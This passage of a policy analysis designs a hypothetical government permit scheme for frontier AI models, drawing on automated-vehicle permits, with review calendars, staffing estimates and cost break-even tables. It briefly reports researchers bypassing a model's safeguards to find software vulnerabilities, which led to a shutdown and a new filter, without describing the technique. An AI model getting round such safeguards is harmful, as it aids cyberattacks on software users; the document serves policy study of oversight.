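Britain gives local authorities a veto over some permits, which California refused to do. Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in force since 15 May 2026, creates permits for automated passenger services. Ministers grant the permits, in some cases through the devolved governments. According to *Automated passenger services permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, a service that resembles a taxi or private hire car needs consent from every taxi licensing authority in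 whose area it may operate. Some services that resemble buses need consent from the local transport body. Ministers must also consult the road authorities and emergency services that a service is likely to affect substantially.

A permit can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months. A company must apply for renewal two to six months before expiry. If the decision is late, the old permit remains valid, but not beyond the five-year maximum (Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*). The US rule on renewals lets an old permit continue indefinitely.

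The duty to consult emergency services would have given San Francisco's firefighters a formal chance to comment before approval. The taxi consent rule is riskier. San Diego's transport agency, which regulates local taxis, cited harm to the taxi industry as one of three reasons for opposing Waymo. A British authority in the same position could withhold consent, and a company serving a large city region may need consent from several authorities. California rejected a local veto partly because it would have created a patchwork of rules. The British scheme is too new to show how often local authorities will refuse consent, or whether they will do so for safety reasons.

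### How far this carries to general-purpose models

A robotaxi regulator can divide injuries by miles driven and compare the result with human drivers. General-purpose models have no measure of use as informative as miles. Millions of harmless conversations are weak evidence about what one skilled attacker could do with a model, so a developer can't build up a safety record for misuse the way Waymo did for driving. Regulators could count ordinary errors in a narrow task such as reading X-rays, but a single error rate for a whole model would mean very little.

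Driverless cars also cause harm in public view. San Francisco's fire crews knew which company's car had run over the hose. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, much less which model, so an AI agency would depend more on what developers report. The Cruise case shows the risk of relying on a company's summary. An AI permit could require the developer to hand over the original logs of a serious incident within a day, and make a misleading report grounds for suspension even if the model turned out to be safe. California's rules already let the DMV suspend a permit immediately when a manufacturer misrepresents safety information.

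Regulators can quickly take driverless cars off the road. They could also shut down a hosted model quickly, but they couldn't withdraw published weights. Partial restrictions are also harder to design for a model than for a car. A car can be kept off freeways and still serve city streets, but a model's ability to find security flaws in software is closely tied to its ability to write and repair software, so restricting the dangerous use would often restrict a valuable one too.

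## A worked permit calendar for a frontier model

The calendar in this section is an invented example, not a forecast of what any legislature will adopt. It covers one frontier model that will run on its developer's own servers. The figures are round numbers that readers can replace with their own.

### How long model evaluations take

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers often get much less. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can often find only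 obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, placed one evaluator inside Anthropic for three weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses this as its example of a fixed period, and warns that a fixed period makes evaluators more likely to run out of time before reaching confident conclusions.

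Government testers have published a few dates. CAISI (2026) completed a full assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 22 days after the model's release and published a summary nine days later. The assessment covered general ability, hacking, biology safeguards and resistance to attempts to bypass the safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared seven days after Kimi K3's release. It covered only hacking, and its overall estimate of the model's ability came from a single set of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

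Both models were already available to the public, so no developer was waiting for the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is closer to a permit case. OpenAI first released it to about 20 government-approved partners on 26 June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*), then released it broadly 13 days later. CAISI did more testing before the broad release, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission.

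On this evidence, a narrow check takes about a week and a broad one takes three or four weeks. Nobody has shown how many more dangers a longer test would find. Reviewers also need time to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that developers have sometimes allowed only hours or days for this before release. The example therefore allows 28 days for testing and 17 for repeating doubtful tests, interpreting the results and writing the decision. The total of 45 days is about twice as long as CAISI took for GLM-5.2.

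Testers that rely on voluntary access may also get no time with a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not receive new models from either company. A permit law would remove this problem for the agency that issues the permit, but not for a foreign institute.

### The calendar day by day

Day 0 is the day the agency accepts the application and the review clock starts.

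| Day | Main step | At the same time | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| −37 | Developer and agency agree on a test plan | Developer files its security and monitoring plans | – |
| −7 | Developer files the rest, and a clerk checks it against the list | Agency sets up its tests | – |
| 0 | Agency accepts the application | Developer fixes the version under review | Public version of the application |
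| 1–28 | Agency team tests the model | Outside experts read the full file | – |
| 14 | Team sends one list of questions | Clock may stop for up to 10 days | – |
| 29–38 | Team repeats doubtful tests and weighs the results | Outside experts meet and vote | – |
| 39–45 | Team writes a draft decision with conditions | Developer checks it for factual errors | Draft decision, on day 45 |
| 46–60 | Reserve, for a late start or a failed test | – | – |
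| 60 | Official grants the permit, with or without conditions, or refuses it | – | Decision, reasons, test summary and experts' vote |

The period before the agency accepts an application also needs a limit. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, but the order sets no timeline for the government's response, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the example, the agency has seven days to tell a developer whether it needs a permit. It also has seven days to check the file, after which the file counts as complete.

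The outside experts could come from federally funded research centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using them as assessors in the current scheme. It says this would take time and resources but would be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

The clock can stop once, while the developer answers the day-14 questions, and restarts when the answers arrive. Tests that don't depend on the answers continue. The head of the agency can also extend the deadline once, by 15 days, for unfinished tests or a serious new finding, and must publish the reason. The agency must therefore decide by day 85 at the latest. If it misses that date, the developer still can't release the model, but it gets its fee back and can ask a court to order a decision.

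### Three versions of the deadline

The table compares three designs, with the third calculated both ways. Delay is assumed to cost $5 million a day, as discussed below, and the figures exclude clock stops and extensions.

| Version | Days from acceptance | If the review is unfinished on the last day | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, release by default | 30 | Developer may release the model | $150 million |
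| 60 days, decision required | 60 | Model waits | $300 million |
| 60 days, then 30 for comment | 90 | Model waits | $450 million |
| 60 days, with comment during testing | 60 | Model waits | $300 million |

In the 30-day version, four weeks of testing leave two days to interpret and write up the results. If no team is free until day 20, the model gets ten days of testing and is then released automatically. For OpenAI's blueprint, which has the same default, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests either funding the agency to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

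When public comment comes last, people have 30 days to respond to the draft, and the decision moves to day 90. In the parallel version, they comment on the public application from day 1 to day 30, early enough for the team to use good points when it repeats its tests. These commenters haven't seen the proposed conditions, so the agency could also accept corrections to the draft for a week after day 45 if it hasn't already used the reserve.

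### How many teams the agency needs

Suppose developers file 24 applications a year and each one occupies a team for 45 days. The agency then needs 1,080 team-days a year. Three teams supply 1,095, counting every day of the calendar, so they are about 99% occupied. Four teams supply 1,460 and are about 74% occupied. (If the 45 days were working days, and each team worked 220 of them a year, it would take five teams to reach 98%.)

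Three teams are enough only if applications arrive evenly, about one every 15 days, but developers often release models close together. In the week of GPT-5.6's broad release, Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Three teams can complete 24.3 reviews a year. If 26 applications arrive in one year, between one and two remain at year's end, and the teams need about five ordinary years to catch up. Four teams can complete 32.4 reviews a year and would clear a backlog of two in about three months.

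In a standard queueing model, applications arrive at random and every review takes exactly 45 days, so an application can wait up to 15 days for a team and still meet the 60-day deadline. With four teams, the average wait is about 11 days, and about 72% of applications meet the deadline. The 15-day extension raises this to about 87%. With three teams, the queue grows for years until the average wait is almost a year and a half, and within the first year or two most applications would probably be late. The meeting on day −37 should improve these figures because it gives the agency five weeks' notice to reserve a team.

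The assumed 24 applications a year are close to CAISI's recent workload. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 23 a year since the first testing agreements in August 2024 (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). But that count includes unreleased models, and CAISI doesn't say how long a typical evaluation took.

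Release rates suggest that demand could be higher. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Fable 5 in June, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in between, a pace of roughly nine releases a year. If five laboratories matched that pace and every version needed a full permit, the agency would receive about 45 applications a year. Six teams would then be occupied 92% of the time, and seven teams 79%. The definition of a substantial modification therefore affects staffing as much as the length of each test does. Shorter tests would also reduce the number of teams needed. If each review took 22 days, as GLM-5.2's assessment did, two teams could handle 24 applications a year at 72% occupancy.

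CAISI has about $15 million this year, while UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may be because CAISI has fewer resources, or because it reported its findings privately. The think tank IFP estimated that monitoring and evaluation would cost $13.7 million, and that all of CAISI's tasks would cost up to $84 million. Even if a team and its computing cost $5 million a year, adding a fourth team would cost no more than delaying one model by one day.

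### What the break-even test says about each version

The break-even test compares the harm a step should prevent with the cost of the days it adds. Suppose 2% of applications are dangerous, each dangerous release causes $10 billion of harm, and delay costs $5 million a day. A step that raises the detection rate by five percentage points prevents an expected $10 million of harm per application (0.02 × 0.05 × $10 billion), which justifies a delay of up to two days. If each dangerous release causes $1 trillion of harm instead, the same step justifies up to 200 days.

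The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value → days justified | Higher value → days justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications that are dangerous | 2% | 0.2% → 0.2 | 10% → 10 |
| Added detection, in percentage points | 5 | 1 → 0.4 | 25 → 10 |
| Harm from a dangerous release | $10 billion | $1 billion → 0.2 | $1 trillion → 200 |
| Cost of a day's delay | $5 million | $1 million → 10 | $50 million → 0.2 |

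A tenfold error in any of these assumptions changes the answer tenfold. The harm estimate matters most only because people disagree about it so much. If the harm is $1 billion, the amount of property damage that the July FRONTIER bill counts as catastrophic, the step justifies a delay of less than five hours. The calculation should use the average harm. If 99 in 100 dangerous releases cause $10 billion of harm and the other causes $1 trillion, the average is $19.9 billion and the step justifies a delay of four days.

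Moving from a 30-day to a 60-day review costs $150 million per application. If the potential harm is $10 billion, the extra month would have to raise the detection rate by 75 percentage points to justify that cost, which is hardly plausible. If the harm is $1 trillion, an increase of 0.75 percentage points would be enough. The shorter review therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the worst case is a costly cyberattack, but not for someone who takes a trillion-dollar catastrophe seriously. These figures assume that the agency finishes its review under either deadline. If an overloaded agency would otherwise let some models through untested, requiring it to decide would raise the detection rate much more than the extra month of testing alone.

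A separate comment period also adds 30 days, so it has to meet the same standard. Taking comments during testing adds no days, so it only has to justify the staff time. If it raises the detection rate by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents an expected $200,000 of harm per application, even at the lower harm figure. Answering the comments might take five team-days, which cost about $70,000 at $5 million per team per year. But that extra work would raise occupancy from 74% to 82% with four teams, and an office with only three teams could no longer keep up.

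The cost of delay is also uncertain. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly sales, $5 million a day is about 6% of revenue. Lost sales can overstate the loss to society, because many customers will use an older model or a rival's in the meantime. But lost sales also leave out any benefit to users beyond the price they pay.

A predictable delay should burden developers less than an unexpected one. They plan launches months in advance, as TechTarget notes, so they could schedule some of the review alongside other preparations. Developers also choose to delay models. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. If the agency tests a model during such a pause, those days of testing add no further delay.

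### Five hard cases

Suppose a clerk finds on day −5 that two test reports name an older version of the model. The clerk sends the developer a list of everything missing, and the clock doesn't start. When the developer refiles, the clerk has three days to check the listed items and can't add new ones. If the clerk does nothing, the file counts as complete. This is safe in the 60-day versions because someone still has to approve the model. In the 30-day version, the same rule could start a countdown to release even though nobody can review the file.

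If a dangerous finding arrives on day 55, the June shutdown of Fable 5 suggests how long a response might take. The government acted three days after release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the one working attack in the report. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the filter, and access returned 19 days after the shutdown.

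In the example, the agency gives the developer the evidence in writing on day 55 and checks within days whether existing models can do the same thing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic said in June it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. If the danger is new, the agency can use its 15-day extension, which gives the developer until day 75 to fix the problem and leaves the agency time to retest. Those 20 days are one more than Anthropic needed. If the fix takes longer, the agency refuses the permit, and the developer can reapply after redoing only the affected tests. In the 30-day version, a finding on day 28 would leave two days, after which the agency could only publish a warning.

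An update during review is harder to handle because the tests apply to one version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version tested no longer resembles the one released. Large changes don't require a new base model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributes all its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). GLM-5.3's score on a test of attacks against hardened software was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

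The developer can therefore replace the version under review only once, before day 28, and the agency then reruns a five-day set of tests for dangerous abilities. The clock continues if the results stay within a margin set in the test plan, but a jump like GLM-5.3's would restart it. The developer can instead get its permit for the original version and apply for an amendment later.

An urgent fix to an approved model needs no new review, but defenders may also need a new model quickly. The agency can then grant a limited permit around day 10, after a week of testing the model's hacking ability and the proposed users' security, while the full review continues. The government did something similar when it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, five days before the public regained access to Fable 5. The main risk is that one of the selected users leaks its access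 or has it stolen, so the permit should name the users and require the developer to keep logs.

Finally, a rival might write on day 29 that the agency's tests missed a dangerous ability. In the parallel version, the team can try the rival's method during the ten days set aside for repeat tests. If the method works, the rival has improved the review, whatever its motive. If it doesn't, the team explains why in the decision. The rival then has ten days to petition on that point alone, and the agency must answer by day 90. The hosted model stays on sale while the petition is pending, but a permit to publish weights would wait for the ruling, due in that case by day 75. At $5 million a day, the wait could cost the developer up to $75 million.
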